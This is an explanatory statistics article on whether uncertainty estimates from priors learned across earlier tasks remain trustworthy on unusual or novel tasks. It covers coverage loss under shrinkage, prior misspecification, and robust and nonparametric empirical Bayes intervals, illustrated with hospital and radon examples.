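# Whether uncertainty from priors learned across tasks can be trusted on novel tasks

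## What does it mean to trust uncertainty from a learned prior?

A learned prior is a probability distribution over the tasks a model may be given, estimated from earlier tasks. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use one when a new task has too little data to give a reliable estimate by itself. The prior provides an initial estimate and a margin of error, and the new observations adjust both. This works well when the new task resembles the earlier ones. It is much less clear whether the margin of error can be trusted when the new task differs from them.

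Suppose a new intensive care unit wants to predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury, but has records of only ten patients, while other hospitals have plenty. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) pooled 400,000 patients from nine databases, one of which covers 207 US hospitals. They fitted models to some of the databases and used these as priors for the others. For most of the general databases, the borrowed data was as useful as records of roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, but for a Chinese children's hospital it was only as useful as records of about 100 on some tasks. These figures measure how accurate the predictions were, not whether the stated probabilities were right.

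### Tasks, priors and forecasts

Each hospital in this example is a task, meaning one learning problem with its own data-generating process. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs, and places a second distribution, called the task distribution, over the tasks themselves. A task can also be much smaller than a hospital. In some experiments in *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021), each intensive-care patient is a task, and the model forecasts that patient's later measurements.

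Let θ stand for whatever differs between tasks, here a hospital's true rate of kidney injury. The prior p(θ) gives the plausibility of each rate before any local data arrive. The likelihood p(D | θ) gives the probability of the local data D if the rate were θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the updated distribution over rates:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D | θ)

Averaging the forecasts for all possible rates, weighted by the posterior, yields the posterior predictive distribution, which is the forecast for the next patient.

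Suppose kidney injury rates across earlier hospitals average 10%, and about 3% of hospitals have rates above 20%. A beta distribution with parameters 4 and 36 fits this description and has the same effect as 40 imaginary patients, 4 of them with kidney injury. Now suppose 3 of the ten real patients develop the condition. The update adds the counts, giving 7 cases in 50, so the forecast for the next patient is 14%. The hospital's own records alone would give 30%. The 95% posterior interval for the hospital's rate runs from about 6% to 25%.

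The prior has four times the weight of the data in this calculation, so any error in the prior carries over to the interval. More generally, Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that a posterior is valid only to the extent that its prior and likelihood match the process that generated the data.

### Three ways to learn a prior

The most transparent way to learn a prior is to pick a family of distributions and estimate its parameters, called hyperparameters, from earlier tasks. The 4 and 36 above are hyperparameters. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes because the prior comes from data instead of prior belief. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) describes the textbook version, in which each group has a true mean, the means follow a normal distribution with centre φ and variance τ², and the analyst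 estimates φ and τ² from all the groups together. The paper's running example is household radon in 82 Minnesota counties, many of them with few measurements.

Meta-learning applies the same idea to the weights of a neural network. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) summarises a version in which each task has its own weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on a set of shared weights θ. Training on many tasks aims to find shared weights that can be adapted well to each task with little data. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) is an algorithm that learns a common starting point for the weights, and *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) interprets that starting point as an empirical Bayes estimate.

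A third route is to pretrain one large network on many tasks and then keep its weights fixed. In this approach, called in-context learning, the network receives the new hospital's ten patients as part of its input and outputs a forecast for the eleventh. It has to infer the task from the examples, and Liu and colleagues relate this to the view of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. Prior-data fitted networks, which train on datasets simulated from a chosen prior, also use this approach. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) describes the line between meta-learning and Bayesian inference as blurry, and the three routes serve the same function for most purposes.

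A beta prior is easier to inspect than the prior in a pretrained network. An analyst can look at the beta distribution and see how much probability it gives to a hospital with a 30% rate. In a pretrained network, the prior is implicit in the training tasks and in what the network learned from them, so the analyst may be unable to read off that probability.

### Right on average, wrong at one hospital

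A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all patients given a 14% chance of developing a condition, about 14% develop it. For intervals, the equivalent is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Neither definition specifies which cases to count, and that choice can greatly change the result.

Average coverage counts over many tasks. Task-specific coverage fixes one task and counts over repeated draws of its data. In symbols, with Cᵢ for the interval and θᵢ for the true value in task i:

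- task-specific coverage of task i: Pr(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ | θᵢ)
- average coverage over n tasks: (1/n) · Σᵢ Pr(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ | θᵢ)

Even if the beta prior for the invented hospitals is exactly right, the 95% intervals have 95% coverage only on average over hospitals drawn from that prior. For a single hospital, coverage over repeated samples of ten patients depends on its true rate. If that rate is 10%, the interval contains it more than 99.9% of the time. At 20%, coverage falls to 62%. At 30%, the interval includes the true rate only when six or more of the ten patients develop kidney injury, which happens about 5% of the time. Fewer than one hospital in a thousand has a rate that high, so these failures have little effect on the average.

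Using a prior to shorten intervals means accepting poor coverage of unusual tasks, even when the prior matches the task distribution exactly. Hoff notes that coverage can approach zero for a group far enough from the rest. The same trade-off appears with real groups. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) reports both the average coverage and the lowest coverage of any subgroup in its simulated trials. When patients were split finely, coverage for some subgroups fell well below the nominal rate, which the paper describes as a trade-off for shorter intervals.

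Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on who is using the interval. Hoff discusses an insurer that sets one premium for everybody with the same number of claims. The insurer needs the average to be right and can tolerate errors on individual clients. But a doctor at the 30% hospital gains little from knowing that intervals elsewhere are slightly too wide. The outlying groups are often the ones of most concern, such as the counties with the most radon.

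Similarly, a model can be calibrated over pooled groups but miscalibrated within each one. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example that can easily be adapted to hospitals. If two equally large hospitals have true risks of 90% and 10%, a model that forecasts 50% for every patient is perfectly calibrated over the pooled patients but off by 40 percentage points at each hospital.

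Real prediction models show milder versions of this. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested three models built at one children's hospital at 47 others. One model was adequately calibrated at only 3 of the 47, and the other two at 9 each. A model counted as adequately calibrated if it showed no statistically significant deviation, and the typical hospital had about 16,000 discharges, enough for fairly small deviations to be significant. The result therefore shows that miscalibration at individual hospitals was common, but gives less evidence of how severe it was.

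In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Across 14 centres or groups of centres, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%, while the average predicted risk ranged from 10% to 53%. They recommend plotting both a confidence interval for the average calibration curve and a wider prediction interval for the curve of a hypothetical new centre. The prediction interval is the relevant one for a hospital that has not yet used the model.

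### Why a low loss is not enough

Much of the evidence on neural networks is reported as one of two summary numbers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. ECE is easy to interpret but hard to estimate well. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates based on bins are biased, and that the bias may not disappear with more data. When ECE is computed on pooled tasks, overconfidence on one task can also cancel underconfidence on another.

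Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, averaged over cases. Its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, but a low log loss doesn't necessarily mean the probabilities are well calibrated, because log loss also rewards telling cases apart. It is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the stated probabilities.

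Take the two hospitals with risks of 90% and 10% again, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecasts for the two hospitals | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.470 | 0.09 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 0 |

The forecaster in the middle row is badly overconfident, since 10% of the patients given a 1% forecast fall ill. It still has a lower log loss than the calibrated forecaster in the top row, because its forecasts account for which hospital is dangerous. Miscalibration contributes about 0.145 of its 0.470 loss, which can't be determined from the total alone.

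The problem also arises in ordinary training. Berta and colleagues tracked both components while training an image classifier and found that they reached their minimums at different times, so the version with the lowest total loss still had some calibration error. Similarly, a method that learns a prior can improve its log loss on new tasks by extracting more from earlier ones, yet still make overconfident forecasts.

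### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers use "new task" and "out of distribution" for several different situations, and results from one do not carry over to another.

The mildest case is a fresh draw from the same task distribution, such as a new hospital from the same population as the hospitals used to learn the prior. Liu and colleagues observe that theoretical work on in-context learning often assumes this. Here the average guarantees apply, and testing on held-out tasks is informative. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that cross-validation over many hospitals in a US database gave a reasonable estimate of a model's performance at new ones. A fresh draw can still be a rare task, as the 30% hospital shows.

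Sometimes the types of task stay the same but their proportions change. Suppose that half of the hospitals adopting the invented model have a true rate of 10% and half have 20%. The prior allowed for all of these tasks, and the coverage at each hospital is unchanged. But average coverage drops from 95% to about 81% because the hard cases have become common.

A task is outside the prior's support if the prior gives it zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no data can raise that probability above zero. The beta prior allows a rate of 30%, and after 300 cases in 1,000 patients its forecast would be 29%. A prior that ruled out rates above 20% would keep the forecast at or below 20%, and its interval would narrow around the wrong answer. More often, the prior omits a mechanism. Mäkinen and colleagues cite type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which share symptoms, although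 one impairs insulin production and the other impairs the response to insulin. A prior learned only from tasks with one mechanism may give the other zero probability. Experiments on transformers, the networks behind current language models, can create this situation deliberately. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) draws training tasks from one part of the task space and tests on the rest.

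Finally, a familiar task may undergo covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes stays fixed. For example, a hospital may admit older patients than the other hospitals did, while age affects risk in the same way. Under a definition like that of Liu and colleagues, which includes the inputs in the task, this is a different task. Separating covariate shift from other task changes is still useful because what the model learned about the relation remains true, though it may not have learned enough about such patients. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tests covariate shift separately from task shift for this reason, and treats a change in input length as a further case.

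Real hospitals rarely differ in just one of these ways. Londschien and colleagues list measuring equipment, treatment policies, admission criteria and the choice of recorded variables as possible reasons their databases differ. Different admission criteria may do little more than shift the inputs, but a different treatment policy can change what the inputs mean. For example, receiving a drug that raises blood pressure is a much stronger sign of danger at a hospital that gives such drugs only to the sickest patients than at one that gives them freely. A model's score at a single "out-of-distribution" hospital can reflect both kinds of change.

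## How badly can an interval miss on a task unlike the earlier ones?

At the invented hospital with a 30% rate of kidney injury, the 95% interval contained the true rate only about 5% of the time. That figure came from one prior and ten patients. When the prior and the data are both normal, an exact formula for coverage shows how quickly it falls as a task becomes more unusual, and how much data the task needs to restore it.

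### Coverage at a given distance from the prior

Suppose the true means of the tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. A new task has true mean θ and provides n observations, which vary around θ with standard deviation σ. The analyst knows τ and σ exactly, which leaves aside any error in estimating the prior. If ȳ is the average of the observations, the posterior is normal with mean wȳ, where

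w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Since w is between 0 and 1, it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, an effect that statisticians call shrinkage. The 95% posterior interval is

wȳ ± 1.96 · √w · σ/√n

An interval based only on the task's own data would be ȳ ± 1.96 · σ/√n, so the prior multiplies the width by √w. With σ = τ and a single observation, the prior makes the interval 29% narrower.

Now take a task k prior standard deviations above the prior mean, so that θ = kτ. Over repeated samples, the estimate averages wkτ, which is too low by (1 − w)kτ. Its standard error, meaning its standard deviation over those samples, is wσ/√n. Dividing the bias by the standard error gives

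b = kσ / (τ√n)

The interval extends 1.96/√w standard errors to each side of the estimate. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

coverage = Φ(1.96/√w − b) − Φ(−1.96/√w − b)

With σ = τ and one observation, coverage is 99% for a task at the prior mean and 96% for a task one prior standard deviation away. It falls to 78% at two standard deviations, 41% at three and 11% at four. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) explains both the high and the low coverage. Near the prior mean, the shrunken estimate has little bias and varies less than the raw average, so the interval covers the true value too often. Far from the prior mean, the bias outweighs the reduction in variance, so the interval covers the true value too rarely.

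Suppose the true mean is 3 and the single observation is exactly 3. The posterior mean is 1.5 and the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.9, so it excludes the true mean even though the observation had no error. The interval includes 3 only if the observation is above about 3.23, which happens 41% of the time.

The width of the interval depends on n, σ and τ, but not on ȳ. Observations of 0 and 10 produce intervals of the same width, so the reported uncertainty doesn't grow when the data are unlikely under the prior.

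Hoff plots the same curve for σ² = τ² = 1. Only about one in 370 tasks drawn from the prior is more than three standard deviations from the prior mean, so these tasks hardly affect the average, but they can be the ones that matter most. Hoff's examples include high-radon counties and students with low test-taking ability.

### Errors towards the average

The bias is always towards the typical task, and its harm depends on the decision. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials, including a scenario in which the treatment did not work for one subgroup of patients. All the shrinkage models had lower overall error than separate estimates for each subgroup. But for the subgroup that did not benefit, coverage was 82% to 93% under one family of shrinkage models and 73% to 81% under another. The estimates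 for these patients moved towards the other patients' benefit, which could make the treatment look helpful for them when it was not.

Weaker shrinkage reduced the bias and improved coverage. Using the estimate for the whole trial population for every subgroup did much worse. In three of the scenarios, the lowest subgroup coverage with this method was between 2% and 39%. Shrinkage was therefore much better than ignoring differences between subgroups, although it didn't fully protect the unusual subgroup.

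*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applied shrinkage to experiments that compare many versions of a product, called arms. About 60% of the arms had coverage above the nominal 95%, and 90% had coverage of at least 90%. The extreme arms, which shrinkage moved the most, tended to have the worst coverage. The paper argues that this loss of coverage is not entirely bad, because shrinkage also reduces the risk of estimating an arm's effect too optimistically.

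That argument works well for a company choosing the best of many arms, since the highest observed result is often partly due to luck. It is less reassuring for a hospital with an unusually high risk, because an error towards the average underestimates that risk.

### How quickly data outweigh the prior

More observations reduce the bias relative to the standard error. The prior is worth n₀ = σ²/τ² observations, like the 40 imaginary patients in the hospital example. The weight on the data is then w = n/(n + n₀) and the bias is b = k√(n₀/n), so coverage depends only on the task's distance from the prior mean and the ratio of n to n₀.

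The table shows the coverage of the 95% interval when σ = τ, so that the prior is worth one observation.

| Prior standard deviations from the prior mean | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 76% | 90% | 94% |
| 4 | 11% | 58% | 84% | 93% |

Measured in standard errors, the bias halves each time the amount of data quadruples. When σ = τ, the bias for a task three prior standard deviations from the prior mean falls from 3 standard errors with one observation to 1.5 with four and 0.75 with sixteen. A task k prior standard deviations away needs 4k²n₀ observations to bring the bias down to half a standard error, which gives coverage of a little over 92%. With σ = τ, that is 36 observations at three standard deviations and 144 at six.

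The prior's benefit shrinks over the same range. It shortens the interval by 29% with one observation but by only 3% with sixteen, when coverage at three standard deviations reaches 90%. A learned prior is most useful when data are scarce, which is also when it can reduce coverage the most on an unusual task.

The value of n₀ determines how many observations count as scarce. For the Minnesota radon data, Yu and Hoff estimate a variance of 0.637 within counties and 0.096 between them, so the prior carries as much weight as measurements from about 6.6 homes. Under the formula, a county three prior standard deviations from the average would need measurements from about 106 homes to reach 90% coverage. County samples ranged from one home to 116.

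Coverage was much better in a simulation based on the same data. Yu and Hoff treated each county's observed mean and variance as the truth, generated 10,000 datasets, and computed posterior intervals for the 82 counties with more than one home. Coverage ranged from about 91% to 98% and averaged about 95%. The average expected width was 1.61, compared with 2.28 for intervals based on each county's own data.

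Part of the reason is probably that these intervals allow for uncertainty about the variance within each county. They replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one for small samples, such as 12.7 for a county with two homes. The simulation shows that the loss of coverage can be modest for a real collection of groups, but it includes only counties already in the data, and one from a different state could be more extreme.

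The same pattern appears with proportions. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, used a prior centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The 95% intervals reached their nominal coverage only for true proportions between roughly 24% and 76%, which is about 1.15 prior standard deviations either side of the centre. The normal formula with σ = τ gives similar limits, with coverage dropping below 95% at 1.13 standard deviations for one observation and at about 1 for many.

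In Lei and Si's calculations, more data helped with extreme proportions, but coverage stayed below 95%. Averaged evenly over all proportions from 0 to 100%, coverage was 81% with 5 observations and 88% with 50. The prior gives extreme proportions less weight than an even spread does, so these averages show coverage when the kinds of task stay the same but the hard ones become more common.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends the repair to many other models. It applies to smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, when the true distribution belongs to the model and the prior puts positive probability around the true parameter (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*). As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the estimate from the data alone, and 95% posterior intervals become valid 95% confidence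 intervals. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2012) summarises this as the prior having no asymptotic influence.

A normal prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood, so the theorem applies even to a task ten standard deviations from the prior mean. But it only describes what happens as the amount of data grows without bound, so an analyst with ten patients cannot tell from it alone whether ten is enough.

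### When more data do not help

Now suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 1. The true mean is still 3, and σ = 1. The posterior is the part of a normal curve centred on ȳ that lies between −1 and 1, which is only the edge of its lower tail.

If the average of the observations is exactly 3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.999 after ten observations, and from about 0.98 to 0.9999 after a hundred. No interval can extend beyond 1, so coverage is zero at every sample size. Ten times as much data makes the 95% interval almost ten times shorter, while an ordinary interval would become only about three times shorter. After a hundred observations, the 95% interval is more than 20 times shorter than the interval from the data alone.

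Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a general version of this behaviour. The theorem applies when the prior and likelihood are log-concave, as they are here, and the support has a suitably smooth boundary. When the true parameter is outside the support, the posterior concentrates at the closest permitted point. Its spread perpendicular to the violated boundary shrinks as 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n.

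Bochkina and Green study cases where the true value lies exactly on the boundary, such as a part of a medical scan that contains no radioactive tracer. There the posterior can also converge at the faster rate, but to the right answer. A very narrow interval at the edge of a prior's range may therefore be either extremely accurate or completely wrong.

### Why the posterior settles on the closest task

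Bayes' rule compares the permitted tasks with one another, and never asks whether any of them fits well. The relevant measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For data from a true distribution p₀, the divergence of a candidate p_θ is

KL(p₀, p_θ) = E[log p₀(x) − log p_θ(x)]

where the average is over data from p₀. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as the candidate gives less probability to what actually happens.

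For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². If σ is 1 and the true mean is 3, the divergence is 2 for a candidate mean of 1 and 4.5 for a candidate mean of 0. The difference is 2.5, so each observation typically multiplies the odds in favour of 1 over 0 by e²·⁵, or about 12. After ten observations, the posterior odds are around 70 billion to one in favour of 1, which is closer to the true mean than 0 but still wrong.

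This also means that data can overcome a prior that treats the true task as rare, but not one that treats it as impossible. Suppose a prior allows only two kinds of hospital, one with a 10% rate of kidney injury and one with a 30% rate, and puts the odds against the second at a million to one. If the true rate is 30%, the divergence of the 10% candidate is about 0.154, and around 90 patients are typically enough to bring the odds to even. If the prior probability of the 30% hospital is zero, no number of patients will be enough.

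Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set that depends on the model, the prior's support and the actual distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior shrinks to a single candidate when that candidate alone has the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), extends the result to models too flexible for a finite list of parameters to describe. A more flexible model may contain a closer approximation to the new task, but the posterior still can't reach the true distribution if everything in the prior's support is some distance from it.

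Berk also showed that the final set may contain several candidates, and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. For example, suppose a prior allows only rates of 25% and 75%, with equal probability, and the true rate is 50%, equally far from both. If 55 of the first 100 patients develop the condition, the odds in favour of 75% are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. If 45 do, the same odds favour 25%. Both outcomes are common, and as more patients arrive, the posterior can go from near certainty in one wrong rate to near certainty in the other.

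Concentration on the closest single candidate also requires technical conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that giving positive prior probability to every neighbourhood of that candidate is not enough. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews work on the importance of convexity, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the model is also in the model. In simulations without convexity, the posterior concentrated on the best mixture of candidates instead of the best single one. Such a mixture may give better forecasts than any one candidate, but it does not identify the closest task.

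Even when the posterior has the right centre, its width can remain wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that fixes the standard deviation of the observations at 1 and estimates only their mean. If the true standard deviation is 2, the posterior still converges to the true mean, but its interval is half as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true mean only about 67% of the time, whether there are a hundred observations or a million. The same could happen to a model that learns from earlier hospitals how much a blood test varies between patients, treats that figure as fixed, and is then used at a hospital where the test varies twice as much.

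## What goes wrong when the prior is estimated from data?

The coverage formula for normal data assumed that the analyst knows the centre and spread of the tasks exactly. In practice, the analyst must estimate both from earlier tasks, and the intervals can then miss too often even on new tasks from the same population. The estimates may be inaccurate, the prior may have the wrong shape, or the earlier tasks may be the wrong ones to learn from. Statisticians have workable remedies for the first two problems, but these don't identify which earlier tasks are relevant.

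### Errors in the estimated spread

Suppose again that the true means of the tasks are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation τ = 1, and that a new task provides one observation y with σ = 1. An analyst who knows τ reports y/2 ± 1.39, which contains the true mean in 95% of tasks. If the analyst instead estimates τ as 0.5, the weight on the observation falls from 0.5 to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the interval becomes 0.2y ± 0.88.

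The observation is the true mean θ plus noise ε, so the error of the new estimate is

θ − 0.2y = 0.8θ − 0.2ε

Both θ and ε have variance 1, so the error has variance 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. The interval extends only 1.06 standard deviations to each side, which gives average coverage of 71%. It misses almost six times as often as it should, even though the new tasks come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

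Overestimating the spread does less harm. If the analyst puts τ at 2, average coverage is 97% and the interval is 26% wider than necessary. But the two errors don't cancel, and an analyst who is equally likely to halve or double the true spread has average coverage of only 84%.

Errors this large are common when there are few earlier tasks. A simple way to estimate τ² is to average y² over the earlier tasks and subtract σ². With ten earlier tasks, the resulting estimate of τ is 0.5 or below about 21% of the time. In roughly half of those cases, the estimate of τ² is zero or negative, which taken literally implies an interval of zero width. With 100 earlier tasks, the estimate of τ is 0.5 or below only about 0.1% of the time.

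Statisticians have known about this problem for decades, although Hoff notes that applied work typically ignores it. Morris proposed widening the interval in 1983. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, give a version of the formula for m earlier tasks. It replaces the posterior variance wσ² with

wσ² + 2y²(1 − w)²/(m − 2)

where y is the distance of the observation from the prior mean. Take the analyst who estimated τ as 0.5 from ten earlier tasks. For an observation of 2, the half-width of the interval grows from 0.88 to 1.80, while for an observation of 0 it stays the same. So this interval, unlike the textbook one, gets wider when the observation is unlikely under the prior. Average coverage in the example rises from 71% to about 87%. The extra term shrinks as m grows, and with 100 earlier tasks the half-width at y = 2 would be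 only 0.98.

Laird and Louis suggested a bootstrap in 1987. The analyst simulates many sets of earlier tasks from the fitted prior, re-estimates the prior from each set, and combines the resulting posteriors. The final interval reflects how much the estimated prior varies across the sets.

Armstrong and colleagues know of no formal result that justifies either adjustment. *Finite sample inference for empirical Bayesian methods* provides intervals with guaranteed coverage for a limited number of cases. In that 2023 paper's simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 counts, coverage exceeded the nominal level, so the intervals were safe but longer than necessary.

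The most effective remedy for error in the estimated prior is to use more earlier tasks. In *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, Xie (2026) simulated tasks whose true means really were normal, with a variance one tenth of the average noise variance. Nominal 95% intervals with a plugged-in prior covered 84.8% of the true means when the prior came from 100 tasks and 94.1% when it came from 1,000. Estimation error alone is therefore a small problem for an analyst with thousands of earlier tasks.

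### A prior with the wrong shape

More tasks do not help if the analyst fits a normal distribution to means that are not normal. Armstrong and colleagues show that the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval can then be as low as 74%, even if the estimated centre and spread are exactly right.

This floor applies when each task's data are very noisy. If σ is much larger than τ, the weight w is close to zero, so the estimate stays near the prior mean whatever the observation. The posterior variance is

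wσ² = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²) ≈ τ²

so the interval is roughly the prior mean ± 1.96τ. It contains the true mean of a task only if that mean is within 1.96 prior standard deviations of the centre.

If tasks are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean covers 95% of them. Coverage can be lower for other distributions. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/z² of any distribution can be z or more standard deviations from its mean. This is 26% for z = 1.96, so the interval could cover as few as 74% of tasks. Coverage is about this low when 74% of tasks are exactly at the mean and 13% are just beyond 1.96 standard deviations on each side, in which case the interval misses every unusual task.

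The danger shrinks quickly as the task's own data get more weight. Armstrong and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if this weight, w, is at least 0.3, coverage cannot fall more than 5 percentage points below the nominal level, whatever the shape of the distribution across tasks. In the Minnesota radon data, where the prior is worth about 6.6 homes, a county reaches 0.3 with three measured homes. The invented hospital falls short, because its ten patients get a weight of 0.2 against a prior worth 40 patients.

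### Guarding against the worst shape

Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual estimate wy but replace the number that sets the width of the interval. Their interval is wy ± χ · wσ, where wσ is the standard error of the estimate. The textbook interval has χ = 1.96/√w. They choose χ as follows:

1. If the estimate for a task has a bias of b standard errors, the interval misses with probability Φ(b − χ) + Φ(−b − χ).
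2. Nobody knows b for a single task, but the size of b is σ|θ|/τ², so the average of b² over all tasks is σ²/τ² for any shape of prior. The analyst can estimate this average from the earlier tasks.
3. Among all distributions of b with this average square, the analyst finds the one with the highest average probability of a miss. It has a simple form. Either all tasks have a bias of the same size, or some have no bias and the others share one large value.
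4. The analyst raises χ until this worst case misses only 5% of the time.

With σ = τ, the textbook χ is 2.77, which guarantees average coverage of only about 93%. The robust χ is about 3.26, which increases the half-width from 1.39 to 1.63. A direct interval, which uses only the task's own data, has a half-width of 1.96. In the worst case, about 93% of tasks are at the prior mean and 7% are 3.7 prior standard deviations away. The robust interval covers nearly all tasks at the mean but only about a third of the distant ones.

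The recommended version also estimates the kurtosis of the true means, a measure of how heavy the tails are. If the means are normally distributed, this version is at most 11.4% longer than the textbook interval when w is at least 0.1, and up to 39% longer when w is smaller.

Simulations in the same paper, covering six shapes of prior at four noise levels, give an idea of how much coverage is lost because of the prior's shape and how much because of estimation. When the prior was estimated from 100 tasks with known noise, the lowest average coverage of the textbook interval was 79%. With the true spread supplied, it was 87%. Coverage of the robust interval with estimated spread and kurtosis never fell below about 93%.

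The paper applies the method to Chetty and Hendren's estimates of how neighbourhoods affect children's later income. Each of the 595 tasks is to estimate how one more year of childhood in a particular US commuting zone affects a child's income rank at age 26. The estimates are so noisy that, for children of parents at the 25th income percentile, the average weight on a zone's own data is 0.09.

| 90% intervals, parents at the 25th percentile | Average half-width, in percentile ranks |
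|---|---|
| Direct | 0.786 |
| Robust | 0.195 |
| Textbook empirical Bayes | 0.123 |

The direct intervals average about ±$643 a year, and the robust ones ±$160. The robust intervals are 58% longer than the textbook ones, which is a large increase, but the textbook intervals could miss the true value up to 23% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The estimated kurtosis was also very high, so a normal prior seems to describe these zones poorly.

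Intervals can be this much shorter than direct ones only because the coverage guarantee is an average across tasks. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result by Pratt implying that an interval with 95% coverage for each task separately can be at most 15% shorter than the direct one. They also point out that an analyst can't directly observe how far a zone's effect is from the value predicted by its characteristics, and so can't tell which zones have poor coverage.

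### Estimating the whole prior

The robust interval is designed for the worst prior shape consistent with a few summary numbers, but the earlier tasks contain more information than that. The distribution of the observations is that of the true means, blurred by noise. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can in principle reverse the blurring and recover the whole prior, which is called deconvolution. Several papers from 2026 use deconvolution to build nonparametric intervals, which assume no particular family for the prior.

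Xie estimates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each task's posterior in this way. Besides their length, the resulting intervals have the advantage of aiming for 95% coverage among tasks with the same observation, whereas the robust interval's coverage is right on average over all tasks. For a hospital that has seen 3 cases in 10 patients, coverage among hospitals with that result is more relevant than coverage among hospitals in general.

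But deconvolution is hard, because different priors can look almost identical after blurring. Xie proves that the error in coverage shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks, m, and that no method of this kind can do better over the class of priors considered. For the least smooth priors in the theory, going from 100 to 10,000 tasks would reduce the error by about 40%, compared with 90% at the usual rate of 1/√m.

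The simulation results look better than this rate suggests. Xie compared three kinds of interval under eight priors, some normal and others with heavy tails, several peaks, or only a few possible values. The table shows the range of results across these priors when the variance of the true means is one tenth of the noise variance.

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage, 100 tasks | Reduction in length, 100 tasks | Coverage, 1,000 tasks | Reduction in length, 1,000 tasks |
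|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 85–94% | 70–74% | 90–98% | 68–71% |
| Robust | 96–97% | 49–55% | 96–100% | 44–48% |
| Nonparametric | 93–96% | 54–59% | 94–97% | 57–68% |

The reductions in length are relative to the direct interval. With 1,000 tasks, the nonparametric intervals were clearly shorter than the robust ones, and their coverage stayed close to 95%. The comparison somewhat favors the nonparametric intervals, since Xie used the simpler robust interval that ignores kurtosis. Xie also tuned the amount of smoothing to reach the target coverage, so the difficulty of deconvolution mainly makes the intervals longer, especially for priors with spikes.

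Coverage depends heavily on how the prior is estimated. Nonparametric maximum likelihood, a popular method, represents the prior as a few isolated points. In *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026), intervals based on this estimate had too little coverage in every setting, while intervals from a Bayesian model that puts a prior on the prior itself had 93% to 100% coverage. *Normal approximations in nonparametric empirical Bayes* (2026) shows that the average coverage of the maximum-likelihood intervals does converge to the right level, but again very slowly.

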